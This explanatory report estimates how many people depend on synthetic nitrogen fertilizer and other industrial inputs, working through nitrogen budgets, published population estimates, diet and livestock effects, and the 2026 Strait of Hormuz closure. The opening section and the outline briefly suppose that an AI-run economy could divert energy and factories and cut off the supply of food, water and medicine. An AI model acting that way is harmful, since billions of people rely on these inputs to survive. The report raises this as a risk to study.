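# How many people depend on synthetic fertilizer, fuel and other industrial inputs

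## What it means to depend on industrial inputs

Industrial inputs are goods and energy that farms, waterworks and hospitals cannot make themselves, such as fertilizer, fuel, electricity, pesticides, chlorine and drugs. Most people alive today rely on them for food, safe water and medical care. The question is how many of those people would die if the supply stopped, even if nobody intended to kill them. A war or a blocked trade route could cut off some of the supply. An economy run by AI systems that used energy and factories for other purposes could, in principle, cut off most of it.

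Discussions usually start from the claim that synthetic nitrogen, the nitrogen fertilizer that factories make from air and fossil fuel, feeds about half of humanity. That figure doesn't measure how many people would starve if the factories closed. The number of deaths could be much lower or higher. Following the nitrogen from the gas well to the human body shows why.

### From natural gas to body protein

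Plants need nitrogen to make DNA and amino acids, the units of protein. Air is 78% nitrogen gas, but plants cannot break the strong triple bond that holds the two atoms of each molecule together. They can use only reactive nitrogen, chiefly ammonium and nitrate dissolved in soil water. The geographer Vaclav Smil (1999) noted in *Detonator of the population explosion* that in intensive farming, a shortage of reactive nitrogen is almost always what limits yields. People cannot make the essential amino acids and get them from plants or from animals that ate plants.

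The Haber-Bosch process breaks the bond in a factory. Fritz Haber demonstrated it in July 1909, and Carl Bosch's engineers at the German company BASF began commercial production on 9 September 1913. A modern plant that runs on natural gas, which is mostly methane, works in three steps:

1. Steam reacts with the gas to give hydrogen and carbon dioxide (overall, CH₄ + 2H₂O → CO₂ + 4H₂).
2. Hydrogen reacts with nitrogen from the air over an iron catalyst, at high temperature and often more than 100 times atmospheric pressure, to give ammonia (N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃).
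3. Ammonia reacts with the carbon dioxide left over from the first step to give urea, a solid that is easy to ship and spread (2NH₃ + CO₂ → CO(NH₂)₂ + H₂O).

Just over 70% of the world's ammonia is made from natural gas and most of the rest from coal, according to the International Energy Agency's *Ammonia Roadmap*. Roughly 40% of the energy input is used as raw material and most of the remainder for heat. Ammonia production accounts for about 2% of the world's final energy use.

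Published tonnages can look inconsistent because some are for ammonia and others are for only the nitrogen in it. The International Fertilizer Association's *Medium-Term Fertilizer Outlook 2025–2029* (2025) puts ammonia output in 2024 at 190.5 million tonnes (Mt). The US Geological Survey summary *Nitrogen (Fixed)—Ammonia* (Brioche, 2026) gives 156 Mt of nitrogen for the same year. Ammonia is 82% nitrogen by weight, so the two figures agree. Factories made 201 Mt of urea in 2024, containing about 94 Mt of nitrogen. Farmers used about 118 Mt of nitrogen in fertilizers of all kinds, and most of the remaining ammonia went into explosives, plastics and fibres.

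Once urea is on the field, an enzyme in the soil turns it into ammonium, and bacteria turn much of the ammonium into nitrate. Roots absorb both, but a large part of the nitrogen is lost first. Ammonia escapes into the air, rain washes nitrate into streams and groundwater, and other bacteria convert nitrate back into nitrogen gas. On flooded rice fields, where farmers often scatter urea onto the water, losses can reach 60 or 70%, according to *Nitrogen and food production* (Smil, 2002).

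Estimates of how much nitrogen crops recover depend on which sources are counted. *Cropland nutrient balance*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), covers the nitrogen reaching cropland from fertilizer, manure, bacteria, the atmosphere and seed. It puts nitrogen use efficiency, the share of this supply that ends up in the harvested crop, at 55% in 2023, with 85 Mt left behind or escaping. *Self-fertilizing crops* (Geurts and Radutoiu, 2025) covers fertilizer alone and gives a much lower share: harvested crops take up only about 35% of the roughly 115 Mt that farmers apply, and about 75 Mt is lost. Both figures can be roughly right because, as Smil explains, crops lose less of the nitrogen from legumes and organic matter than of fertilizer nitrogen, which raises the overall average. The lower figure suggests that, if supplies suddenly stopped, a field that went without 100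 kg of fertilizer nitrogen would probably lose well under 50 kg of nitrogen from its next crop, although the loss would grow as the soil's own reserve ran down.

Nitrogen is also lost between harvest and meal. In Smil's budget for the mid-1990s, land growing food and feed received about 160 Mt of nitrogen a year from all sources, including recycled crop residues. The crops grown for people and animals contained 53 Mt, and the food made from them contained 21 Mt. Livestock account for much of that drop, since they ate 33 Mt in feed and returned about 5 Mt in meat, eggs and milk. Overall, the land received about 8 kg of nitrogen for every kilogram that ended up in food.

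The six billion people alive in 2000 held about 6 Mt of nitrogen in their bodies, or 1 kg each. Only 0.3% of the nitrogen they digested in a year went into new body protein, and they excreted the rest. People therefore carry no useful reserve of nitrogen and depend on a new supply every year.

### Where crops got nitrogen before 1913

Before the Haber-Bosch process, most new reactive nitrogen came from bacteria. Some of these bacteria, called rhizobia, live in nodules on the roots of legumes such as beans, clover and soybeans. They turn nitrogen gas into ammonia for the plant. In return, the plant feeds them and keeps oxygen in the nodule low, because oxygen disables the enzyme that splits the gas. Geurts and Radutoiu write that legumes can fix up to 400 kg of nitrogen per hectare this way. The main cereals, maize, rice and wheat, have no such nodules. They now receive half of all synthetic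 nitrogen, according to *Breeding progress of nitrogen use efficiency of cereal crops, winter oilseed rape*, a study of long-term variety trials.

Farmers supplied cereals with nitrogen from legumes by rotating the two crops, or by ploughing clover or vetch into the soil as green manure, which took up land that could have grown food. They also returned straw, animal manure and human waste to the fields, which moved reactive nitrogen around without creating any. Rain added a little more nitrogen, some of it fixed by lightning.

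According to Smil, these methods never supplied more than 120–150 kg of nitrogen per hectare, even where farmers could grow crops all year and used the methods as intensively as possible. National averages were far lower. In the early twentieth century, Chinese farms applied about 50 kg per hectare and fed about 5.5 people per hectare on an almost entirely vegetarian diet. By about 2000, China applied nearly 200 kg of synthetic nitrogen per hectare and fed more than ten people per hectare, with much more meat in their diet.

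Mines and coke ovens supplied a small extra amount of nitrogen. In the nineteenth century, ships carried guano, the dried droppings of seabirds, from islands off Peru, and later Chilean saltpeter, a natural nitrate from the Atacama Desert. Ovens that turned coal into coke gave ammonium sulfate as a by-product. In 1900, the nitrate and ammonium sulfate together supplied the world's crops with less than 0.5 Mt of nitrogen, when 1,625 million people lived off about 850 million hectares of cropland. Farmers now apply more than 200 times as much. Guano and saltpeter could not supply that much, and Brioche reports that natural nitrate deposits contribute very little to today's supply.

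Most of the dependence on synthetic fertilizer developed well after the process for making it was invented. In China, synthetic fertilizer supplied under 2% of the nitrogen going to crops in 1950 and 75% by about 2000, according to IFDC, a fertilizer research centre.

### Three meanings of dependence

People who say that humanity depends on synthetic nitrogen may have any of three quantities in mind:

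- The synthetic share of food nitrogen is the fraction that came out of an ammonia plant. It describes the food supply as it is. Smil put it at about 40% of dietary protein in the mid-1990s.
- The historical counterfactual is the number of people the world would support today if nobody had invented the process. Without it, Smil wrote in 1999, almost two-fifths of the world's population "would not be here". Many of those missing people would never have been born, which is different from dying of hunger.
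- Deaths from withdrawal are the excess deaths, above the number expected anyway, that follow when a population already living on the input loses it.

The first two figures are close in Smil's work, which may be why writers often use one in place of the other. They don't have to match, and neither determines the third.

An imaginary island of 1,000 people shows how much they can differ. Its fields produce 2,000 rations of grain a year, each enough to keep one person alive for that year. People eat 800 rations and feed the other 1,200 to animals, which yield 200 rations of meat and milk, so everyone has just enough. Imported fertilizer provides 60% of the nitrogen in the crops, so the synthetic share is 60%.

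Suppose fertilizer had never reached the island. Its people would have cleared more land, grown beans between grain crops and kept fewer animals, and the population would have settled at 700. On the counterfactual measure, 300 of the island's 1,000 people (30%) owe their existence to fertilizer.

Now suppose the shipments stop and the next harvest falls by half, to 1,000 rations. If the islanders slaughter the animals and eat all the grain, nobody has to starve. If the owners keep feeding 600 rations to their animals, which provide 100 rations of meat and milk, the island has 500 rations for 1,000 people and at least 500 die. If fuel for pumps and tractors also stops and the harvest falls to 300 rations, at least 700 die even if the islanders slaughter all the animals (not counting the meat this provides). The synthetic share is 60% in all three cases, but deaths range from none to at least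 70% of the islanders.

Real countries have similar slack, but some have much more than others. Rich countries used about 35% of nitrogen fertilizer around 2000, and Smil judged that they could cut their use by half or even two-thirds and still feed themselves adequately if they ate less meat and exported less food. But he thought fertilizer made the difference between malnutrition and an adequate diet for at least a third of humanity, in the most populous countries. Those people would be at risk of malnutrition without it, but malnutrition kills only some of the people it affects.

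Losing an industrial input can also be worse than never having had it. If synthetic nitrogen were withdrawn, the world would have to feed its present population with perhaps one growing season to adjust, whereas a world that never had it would have had a century to adapt its farmland, diets and family sizes.

### Choices to make before estimating

An estimate of deaths from withdrawal means little until its author has fixed the scenario. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route out of the Persian Gulf, gives a current example. IFA's *Medium-Term Fertilizer Outlook 2026-2030* (2026) reports that traffic almost completely stopped after 28 February 2026, and IFA's forecasters had to make most of the same choices:

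- Which inputs stop. They often fail together. In 2024 the countries exposed to the closure accounted for 34% of world trade in urea, but also for 49% of trade in sulfur, which phosphate fertilizer plants need, and the affected region for 20% of trade in liquefied natural gas, on which South Asian ammonia plants rely. An estimate for nitrogen alone is narrower than most real cases.
- How fast they stop. A decline over thirty years leaves time to breed crops and change diets. In a sudden stop the calendar matters too, because a shipment that misses the weeks when farmers fertilize does little for that harvest.
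- How long the stop lasts. IFA's scenarios run from a three-month war, with supply back to normal after another 120 days, to a "structural break" of 18 to 36 months or more with no return to normal.
- Whether stocks remain, both of inputs and of food. Brazil, Europe and the United States had fertilizer inventories in place before the closure, while India and much of Southeast Asia still had to buy. Stocks of ammonia itself can be thin. By Brioche's estimates, US producers held 440,000 tonnes of nitrogen at the end of 2025, about eleven days of national consumption, and the government keeps no stockpile.
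- Whether people are free to respond. Farmers can switch crops, plant legumes or save nitrogen for the fields that need it most, and households can eat grain that would have gone to animals. All of this requires that they still control the land and can still buy, sell and move food. Governments can help or get in the way: China, Russia, Türkiye and Egypt introduced or widened limits on fertilizer exports after the closure.

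IFA expected world nitrogen use to fall by only 1–2% in its two milder scenarios and by up to 4% after a twelve-month war. The declines are small partly because most of the world's ammonia plants lie outside the Gulf and kept running, and partly because farmers cut back on other nutrients before nitrogen. They are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if most plants stopped. The structural break comes closest to that case, but IFA described it without modelling it. IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026) reported that the strait was still closed in mid-September. By then, the disruption had outlasted the six-month war in IFA's middle scenario.

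After fixing the scenario, this report derives the estimate that half of humanity depends on synthetic nitrogen, then corrects it for diet, livestock and farming methods. It next covers fuel, irrigation, pesticides and mined nutrients, and estimates the harvest that would remain if every industrial input stopped. It then estimates the deaths that the smaller harvest would cause and, separately, the deaths from untreated water and from the loss of medicines and electricity. It checks these results against countries that have lost fertilizer or fuel. Finally, it examines how much energy and industry human survival requires, how an AI-run economy might stop providing it, and what the total would be under each scenario.

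## How the estimate that half of humanity is fed by synthetic nitrogen is derived

The claim that synthetic nitrogen feeds half of humanity rests on a few calculations, the best known of which date from 1997 to 2008. Researchers have added up the nitrogen that reaches crops, compared how many people a hectare supported before and after fertilizer, measured yields on plots that receive none, and worked out how many diets the nitrogen in fertilizer could supply. Most estimates fall between 40 and 50% of the world's population. They support one another less strongly than their agreement suggests, because some start from the same data and they don't all measure the same kind of dependence.

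### Adding up the nitrogen in fields and food

Smil multiplied the share of food protein that comes from cropland by the share of cropland's nitrogen that comes from ammonia factories. He explained the calculation most fully in a 1999 lecture, *Long-Range Perspectives on Inorganic Fertilizers in Global Agriculture*.

In the mid-1990s, the world's food supply contained 24.5 Mt of nitrogen a year. Cropland supplied 21 Mt of that, either directly or through animals that ate feed crops. Pasture, fish and other aquatic foods supplied the other 3.5 Mt. Cropland's share, the first fraction, is therefore about 85%, which Smil rounded up to "almost nine-tenths" in his essay for *Nature*.

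For the second fraction, Smil estimated every flow of nitrogen into the world's fields. The figures in the table come from his 2002 flow chart. The entry for irrigation water and seed is his total of about 170 Mt minus the other rows.

| Source of nitrogen reaching cropland, mid-1990s | Mt per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic fertilizer | 78 | 46% |
| Fixation by bacteria | 33 | 19% |
| Recycled crop residues, manure and other wastes | 32 | 19% |
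| Deposition from the atmosphere | 20 | 12% |
| Irrigation water and seed | about 7 | 4% |
| Total | about 170 | 100% |

Fertilizer is the most accurately known of these flows because companies record what they make and sell, while nobody measures how much nitrogen bacteria fix or farmers plough back. In *Nitrogen in crop production* (1999), Smil put the recycled nitrogen at 28 to 36 Mt and the total at 151 to 186 Mt. He estimated the synthetic share at 44–51%, or "about half". Multiplying that share by 85% gives 37–43% of the world's dietary protein, which he summarised as 40%.

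Converting the amount of protein into a number of people is a convention. Nearly everyone eats a mixture of synthetic and other nitrogen, so "40% of humanity" means that the synthetic part would supply all the nitrogen in the diets of 40% of people.

Smil's range of 37–43% is probably too narrow, because in the two years before he published it he had moved his estimate by more than the range's width, using much the same data. His earlier paper, *Global population and the nitrogen cycle* (1997), used lower values for both fractions. According to a summary on the blog xefer (2004), it attributed 40% of the nitrogen in crops to fertilizer and 75% of the nitrogen in dietary protein to crops. The product is 30%, which the summary rounds to one-third.

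His method also treats nitrogen from any source as equally likely to end up in a crop, although crops take up a smaller share of the nitrogen from fertilizer than from other sources. Harvested crops and their residues contained 85 Mt of nitrogen in his budget. If crops took up only 35% of the fertilizer nitrogen, the share that Geurts and Radutoiu give for recent years, then 27 Mt of the 85 Mt came from fertilizer, or 32% instead of 46%.

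The estimate rises if it includes the synthetic nitrogen in manure and crop residues. Smil counted these as a separate source, but much of their nitrogen came from fertilizer that farmers had spread in earlier years. Hannah Ritchie explains in Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) that larger harvests also allowed farmers to keep more animals, which produced more manure to spread. If recycled material has the same synthetic share, *s*, as the crops it came from, then *s* = (78 + 32*s*) / 170, so *s* is 57%.

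The next table is a reconstruction from Smil's mid-1990s flows, and he didn't publish these variants himself.

| Assumption | Synthetic share of crop nitrogen | Synthetic share of food protein |
|---|---|---|
| Equal uptake from all sources, recycled nitrogen counted as non-synthetic (Smil) | 46% | 39% |
| Crops take up 35% of fertilizer nitrogen | 32% | 28% |
| Recycled nitrogen traced back to its origin | 57% | 48% |
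| Both changes | 42% | 36% |

The bottom row seems the most realistic for the 1990s, though it may be a little low because fertilizer nitrogen that one crop doesn't take up can stay in the soil and feed a later one. The two errors in Smil's method largely cancel, so his 40% is a reasonable figure for its time.

It is out of date, however. Farmers now apply about 115 Mt of fertilizer nitrogen a year, nearly 50% more than in his budget. The FAO figures in the previous section (55% efficiency, with 85 Mt left behind or escaping) imply that cropland received about 190 Mt in 2023 from all the sources FAO counts, with fertilizer supplying about 60%. FAO leaves out crop residues, and adding 15–20 Mt for them lowers fertilizer's share to about 55%. If cropland still supplies 85% of food protein, Smil's method now gives 47–52%. Citing Smil for "half of humanity" overstates what he found in the 1990s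 but is close to what his method would give today.

### Allowing for surplus protein in rich countries

Smil wrote that his 40% both overestimates and underestimates real dependence. In rich countries in the mid-1990s, almost 100 g of protein was available per person per day, 55 g of it from animals. Fertilizer there mostly added meat and milk to diets that already contained enough protein. In the low-income countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, the average was about 66 g, 18 g of it from animals, which left much less beyond what people needed.

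Smil therefore made a second estimate that leaves out rich countries. Fertilizer provided about 55% of the nitrogen reaching fields in low-income countries, and crops supplied 92% of the protein people ate there. Multiplying the two gives 51%, so synthetic nitrogen accounted for at least half of the protein in their diets. He equated this with feeding 2.2 billion people, roughly 40% of the world's population in 1996, and described these people as dependent on ammonia synthesis "for their very survival".

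The two estimates of 40% agree by coincidence. The first averages synthetic nitrogen's share over everyone's food, including American beef. The second counts only poor countries, where the synthetic share was higher, and assumes that rich countries could do without fertilizer. But US farm exports in the late 1990s contained about a third of the nitrogen in the country's harvest, and people in some poor countries relied on imported grain, so fertilizer used in the US also fed people whom the second estimate leaves out. The second estimate may also be too high in another respect, because an average of 66 g a day includes many people in low-income countries who ate more than they needed.

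Smil also considered a world that shared its food equally. He thought it would need a harvest about 10% smaller, but that at least a third of the nitrogen in that harvest would still have to come from synthetic ammonia. He thought such sharing was extremely unlikely.

### Comparing people fed per hectare

The estimate can also be made without tracking nitrogen. In 1900, when farmers used almost no manufactured or mined nitrogen, each hectare of cropland supported 1.9 people. Smil applied that density to the 1.5 billion hectares cultivated in the late 1990s and got 2.9 billion people. He raised this to 3.2 billion to allow for grazing and fisheries, an adjustment that may count some food twice, since people in 1900 also ate fish and grazed meat. By this estimate, farming without synthetic nitrogen could have fed 53% of the six billion people then alive, and only on the meagre diets of 1900,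 leaving 47% without food. On the average diet of the 1990s, it could have fed 2.4 billion, or 40%, leaving 60% without food.

The most widely copied figures come from a similar comparison by Erisman and colleagues (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*. They estimated that a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008, and assumed that other improvements, such as better varieties and machinery, would have raised productivity by 20% between 1950 and 2000 without additional nitrogen. They concluded that nitrogen fertilizer fed 44% of the world's population in 2000 and 48% in 2008.

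Their article doesn't set out the arithmetic. The following reconstruction comes within a percentage point of their answer for 2008:

1 − (1.9 × 1.2) / 4.3 = 47%

The formula also works for 2000, when about 6.1 billion people lived off about 1.5 billion hectares, or 4.1 people per hectare. With the unrounded ratio, it gives 44%.

Erisman and colleagues did not explain how they arrived at the assumed gain of 20%. Each ten percentage points added to it lowers the estimated share of people fed by synthetic nitrogen by about 4.4 points.

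| Assumed gain from other improvements | People per hectare without synthetic nitrogen | Share of the 2008 population fed by it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.90 | 56% |
| 10% | 2.09 | 51% |
| 20% (as published) | 2.28 | 47% |
| 30% | 2.47 | 43% |
| 50% | 2.85 | 34% |
| 75% | 3.33 | 23% |
| 100% | 3.80 | 12% |

The best defence of a gain of only 20%, which seems small after a century of plant breeding, irrigation and mechanisation, is that many of those improvements work only with extra nitrogen. Short-stemmed wheat and rice yield far more than older varieties when heavily fertilized, partly because the older plants grow tall and fall over. Without fertilizer the difference is much smaller. Smil quotes the plant breeder Norman Borlaug, who compared the new varieties to catalysts and fertilizer to the fuel. If breeding and nitrogen produce a gain together, taking away the nitrogen removes most of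 that gain, however much of it is credited to breeding.

The case for a higher figure is that people without the Haber-Bosch process would have looked for substitutes. Chemists already had other ways of fixing nitrogen from the air. Erisman and colleagues describe these as inefficient and expensive, but a century of work might have improved them. Farmers could also have planted more legumes. Ritchie doubts that legumes would have come close to filling the gap, because in western Europe in the late nineteenth century they yielded less than half as much as staple crops, and people tend to eat fewer of them as incomes rise. A gain of 50% therefore seems a generous upper limit, and it would put the share at 34%.

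Changes in diet, by contrast, make the published 48% too low as a guide to how many people could be fed at today's standard. The number of people fed per hectare does not reflect what those people eat, and average meat production per person rose over the century. A hectare farmed by the methods of 1908 would therefore support fewer than 1.9 people on the diet of 2008.

The rise from 44% to 48% in eight years is little evidence of a change in fertilizer's role, because the calculation assumes that other improvements stopped increasing the number of people fed per hectare in 2000 and attributes all later increases to nitrogen. Extending the calculation to 2023, with the same area of cropland and about 5.1 people per hectare, gives 55%. The result is 51% if the other improvements continue at their earlier pace.

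### Evidence from long-running field trials

Agronomists can measure fertilizer's contribution more directly with long-term trials. They grow the same crops on neighbouring plots for decades, leave some plots unfertilized, and treat the difference in yield as the fertilizer's effect. In *The contribution of commercial fertilizer nutrients to food production*, Stewart and colleagues (2005) reviewed trials covering 362 seasons of crop production and judged it reasonable, and perhaps conservative, to attribute at least 30–50% of crop yield to commercial fertilizer.

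Later writers changed this finding when they repeated it. Erisman and colleagues reported that 30–50% of the crop yield *increase* was due to nitrogen, and Our World in Data also refers to "yield increases". The two versions differ a good deal. By Erisman and colleagues' figures, the number of people supported by a hectare rose by 2.4 over the century, from 1.9 to 4.3. Between 30 and 50% of that increase is 0.7 to 1.2 people, which is only 17–28% of the 4.3 people supported in 2008.

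They attribute 2.0 of those 2.4 people, or 84% of the increase, to nitrogen. If nitrogen had produced only 30–50% of the increase, their 48% would be far too high. The trials they cite as independent support do support their estimate, but only when the trial findings are stated in the original wording.

Commercial fertilizer also contains phosphorus and potassium, so nitrogen alone accounts for somewhat less than the 30–50%. The trial results also apply only to fields that normally receive fertilizer. Many African farmers use very little, so their harvests would hardly change without it. Because the soil's nutrient reserves run down slowly, an average over several decades probably overstates the loss in the first season after a cut-off and understates later losses if the cut-off lasts.

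### Counting diets country by country

Lorenzo Rosa and Paolo Gabrielli produced the main recent estimate in a 2023 study, which they summarise in Rural 21's *Producing nitrogen fertiliser with net-zero CO₂ emissions*. They start from the fertilizer and follow it to the plate. For each country, the calculation is roughly:

people fed = fertilizer nitrogen applied × share taken up by crops × share that survives from farm to fork ÷ nitrogen in one person's yearly diet

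Adding up the results for all countries gives an estimate that the 107 Mt of synthetic nitrogen applied in 2019 produced food for 3.8 billion people, or 49% of the world's population that year.

Published averages allow a rough check. Rosa and Gabrielli write that only about 20% of synthetic nitrogen ends up feeding people, which would be 21 Mt. According to *Quantifying the role of nitrogen in achieving global Sustainable Development Goals*, the average diet contained 5.4 kg of nitrogen per person in 2022. Dividing one by the other gives 4.0 billion people, close to the published figure. But Rosa and Gabrielli also give a global average uptake of 46% and farm-to-fork losses of 41–44%, which imply that about 26% of the nitrogen reaches people, enough for 5.2 billion. The gap probably arises because some of the heaviest users of fertilizer are also among the most wasteful, so a simple average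 overstates the total.

The results for the three largest users show how much countries differ. The last column is the second divided by the third.

| Country | Synthetic nitrogen used in 2019 (Mt) | People fed by it (millions) | Nitrogen per person fed (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 27 | 530 | 51 |
| India | 19 | 646 | 29 |
| United States | 12 | 480 | 25 |

The United States had about 330 million inhabitants in 2019, so its fertilizer "feeds" nearly 150% of its population. This is partly because of exports, since the calculation attributes diets to the country where farmers spread the fertilizer. The figure is a number of diets and can't be the number of Americans who would go hungry without the fertilizer. The global figure of 3.8 billion is also a number of diets.

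Dividing by diet also has the odd effect that the number of people "fed by synthetic nitrogen" goes up if everyone eats less protein, even though the world would then depend on fertilizer less. Rosa and Gabrielli give a median intake of 84 g of protein a day and a recommended intake of about 50 g. If everyone ate the recommended amount, the same fertilizer would provide enough nitrogen for 6.4 billion diets.

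Even so, the method is a useful check on Smil's because it doesn't require estimates of how much nitrogen bacteria fix or how much manure farmers spread, the weakest entries in his budget. It depends instead on nitrogen losses, which largely cancel out in Smil's calculation because he divides one input by another. Like Smil's method, it may misjudge how much fertilizer nitrogen crops take up, since the 46% appears to be an average for all the nitrogen they receive. If crops took up only 35% of the nitrogen in fertilizer, the 3.8 billion would fall to 2.9 billion, or 37% of the population. As with Smil's budget, tracing the synthetic nitrogen in manure would raise the figure again.

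Countries exported 47 Mt of synthetic nitrogen in 2019, or 38% of world production. Rosa and Gabrielli estimate that 1.07 billion people ate food that relied on imported fertilizer and another 710 million ate food that relied on fertilizer made domestically from imported natural gas, for a total of 1.78 billion. Including imported gas changes which countries look secure. China exported 5.6 Mt more nitrogen than it imported, but it becomes a net importer once the gas it buys from abroad is counted.

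Mingolla and Rosa (2025) put the number at 1.8 billion in *Low-carbon ammonia production is essential for resilient and sustainable agriculture*, which compares ways of making ammonia with lower emissions. Capturing the carbon dioxide from existing processes would leave importers just as dependent on natural gas. Making ammonia from electricity or biomass could end that dependence, but at two to three times the cost.

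These 1.8 billion people are exposed to trade disruptions, but a disruption would not necessarily cut off their food. IFA forecast only a small fall in world nitrogen use even for a twelve-month war around the Strait of Hormuz.

### How many of the estimates are independent

Readers who look up the figure today will probably find Our World in Data's chart *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026), which covers 1900 to 2023. According to its notes, the compilers read the shares off the graph in Erisman and colleagues' article, drew straight lines between the points, and multiplied the shares by world population. The graph's estimates end in 2008, and the compilers held the share at 48% after that, so the number of people in the chart keeps rising only because the population does.

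The compilers note that 48% is consistent with Rosa and Gabrielli's result for 2019. That is a fair reason to keep the number, but it doesn't make the chart a separate estimate. Many other pages that give the figure aren't separate estimates either. Carnegie Science's *Green fertilizers could revolutionize agriculture and increase food security* repeats the 3.8 billion from Rosa's earlier work. Environmental Investigation Agency's *Climate, conflict and synthetic fertilisers are sowing the seeds of instability*, a campaign group's article, repeats the 1.8 billion but changes half of humanity to half of the world's food production. Geurts and Radutoiu likewise write that synthetic fertilizer supports just under half of the food supply. The share of food equals the share of people only if everyone eats the same diet.

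Behind all these pages are three bodies of evidence:

- Nitrogen accounts. Smil and Rosa and Gabrielli used different years, data and arithmetic, and reached 40% and 49%. They count as two estimates, although both are uncertain about how much fertilizer nitrogen crops take up.
- People per hectare. Smil's comparison with 1900 and the estimate by Erisman and colleagues start from the same density of 1.9 people per hectare and use nearly the same reasoning. They are better treated as one estimate, with a result that depends on an assumed 20%.
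- Field trials. Stewart and colleagues measured yields, so their result owes nothing to the other two approaches, but it covers all fertilizer nutrients and only the places where someone ran a trial.

The three approaches also measure different things. Nitrogen accounts estimate how much of the nitrogen in food comes from synthetic fertilizer. Comparisons with 1900 or 1908 estimate how many people could be fed if synthetic fertilizer had never been adopted. Field trials come closest to measuring the effect of withdrawing fertilizer, because they grow modern crops without it, but they measure grain, not deaths. The results cluster near one half partly by luck, so it would be a mistake to treat each one as confirming the others.

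With current farming and diets, a fair estimate is that synthetic nitrogen feeds about 35–60% of humanity, or roughly 3 to 5 billion of 8.3 billion people. The low end comes from assuming that crops take up fertilizer poorly or that other improvements bring a large gain. The high end comes from tracing the nitrogen in manure back to the factory, or from treating modern diets as a requirement. One half is a sensible central figure, but the evidence is not precise enough to support 48% without a margin of error.

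Different diets and farming methods could move the answer well outside that range. *Sevenfold variation in global feeding capacity depends on diets, land use* estimates that today's farmland could feed 3 to 14 billion people with organic fertilizer alone, with the higher numbers possible only if people eat much less animal protein.

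## How diet, livestock and farming methods change the nitrogen estimate

Half of humanity would not necessarily starve without synthetic nitrogen, because the estimates of 40 to 50% are based on how people now use crops and where farmers now get nitrogen, and both could change. Much of today's harvest never becomes food, so the number of people fed could fall by less than the harvest. Farmers could also replace some of the missing nitrogen, but most replacements take years to build up, and the reserves in soil and manure would shrink in the meantime.

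### Where the world's crops go

In 2020, people directly ate 45% of the calories grown on the world's cropland, livestock ate 40%, and biofuel and other non-food uses took 15%, according to Project Drawdown's *We could feed 14.5 billion with today’s cropland. Why aren’t we?* The livestock returned 5% of the total as meat, milk and eggs, so half of the calories became available as food. *Energetic closure of the spatially resolved global food system* (2024) shows a similar surplus for 2015, when cropland produced 5,980 kcal per person per day and people metabolised 2,396.

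If people ate all the feed crops themselves, 85% of crop calories would be available as food instead of 50%, an increase of 70%. The food left after a poor harvest is therefore roughly:

food compared with today = (1 − share of harvest lost) × (1 + 0.7 × share of feed crops that people eat instead)

| Harvest lost | Animals eat the same share of crops as now | People eat half of the feed crops | People eat all of the feed crops |
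|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 108% | 136% |
| 33% | 67% | 90% | 113% |
| 50% | 50% | 68% | 85% |
| 70% | 30% | 41% | 51% |

By this formula, the world could lose 41% of its harvest and still have as much food as now if animals ate no crops. Using biofuel crops as food would add a little more.

In practice the gain would be smaller, because people can't eat everything farmers grow as feed, and the surplus is often far from the people who would need it. In India, people directly ate 79% of crop calories in 2020, compared with 17% in the United States, according to ZME Science's *Global farmlands already grow enough food to feed 15 billion people*. India therefore has little feed to redirect and would depend on shipments from countries that grow more of it.

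In Resilience's *N-fertilizers have changed how we farm* (2024), Gunnar Rundgren, who has long worked in organic farming, gives this overproduction as one reason to reject the claim that half of humanity would starve without fertilizer. He also argues that nobody has shown that fertilizer caused the population to grow, and that cheap food may have encouraged people to have more children. That second argument is about how the population would have grown without fertilizer, and has no bearing on what would happen if fertilizer were taken away now.

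### How many people farmland could feed without synthetic nitrogen

Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui (2023), in *Sevenfold variation in global feeding capacity*, modelled how many people the world's present farmland could feed with and without synthetic nitrogen. Six drivers determine how much food nitrogen a hectare yields. Higher crop yields, higher grass yields, more efficient livestock and greater use of straw and other residues as feed all increase it. Feeding more crops to animals reduces it, and so does keeping more of the farmland as grass. The central equation amounts to:

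food nitrogen per hectare = C(1 − a) + e(aC + G + R)

Here C is the nitrogen in harvested crops and a is the share of it that animals eat. G and R are the nitrogen in the grass and in the residues that animals eat, and e is the share of all feed nitrogen that ends up in meat, milk and eggs. Each amount is an average over cropland and grassland together.

The figures for 2013 show how it works. C was 15.8 kg, a was 57%, G was 15.9 kg, R was 2.0 kg and e was 8.6%. Crops that people ate or used directly supplied 6.8 kg per hectare and livestock 2.3 kg, or 9.1 kg in total. Multiplying by 4.84 billion hectares, keeping the 72% that reaches the food supply and dividing by 4.43 kg per person gives 7.2 billion people, which was the world's population that year. (Animals eat a larger share of crop nitrogen than of crop calories, probably because feed includes protein-rich soybean meal.)

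Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui calibrated the model on data for 1961 to 2013, when food nitrogen rose from 3.2 to 9.2 kg per hectare. The model closely reproduces population growth over that period, but this is a weak test because the food supply per person comes from the same FAO statistics. The match shows that the model's figures are consistent with each other, but it doesn't test how farms would perform without fertilizer. Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui acknowledge that large-scale data on organic farming are lacking.

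They then set yields and livestock efficiency at what they considered plausible upper limits and varied the share of crops fed to animals from 70% to zero. With unlimited synthetic nitrogen, the farmland could feed about 8 to 20 billion people. Without it, the range is about 3 to 14 billion and depends heavily on nitrogen use efficiency, because farmers can't make up for lost nitrogen by applying more fertilizer, so each kilogram lost reduces the harvest.

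At today's nitrogen use efficiency, 44% in the model, farming without synthetic nitrogen could feed at most 7.4 billion people. Feeding 13.9 billion would require an efficiency of 70%, which only Austria, Denmark, France, Germany and the United States have reached while keeping yields high. Farmers would also have to return 80% of the manure nitrogen that could go to cropland, up from 35%.

Both maximums also assume new sources of nitrogen. Farmers would plant fodder legumes on about 100 million hectares of fallow land and add them to rotations on half of all cropland. Bacteria would fix 102 Mt of nitrogen a year instead of 69 Mt. Cities would return 30% of the nitrogen in food to farms as treated sewage and food waste, up from 5%.

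At today's efficiency and without these new sources, the paper estimates that about 5 billion people could be fed on "current diets", meaning that animal products supply 35% of protein, as they do now. Without synthetic nitrogen, crop yields in the model fall so far that livestock eating only grass and residues would supply that share. The 5 billion estimate therefore depends on animals eating no crops, whereas farmers now feed them some.

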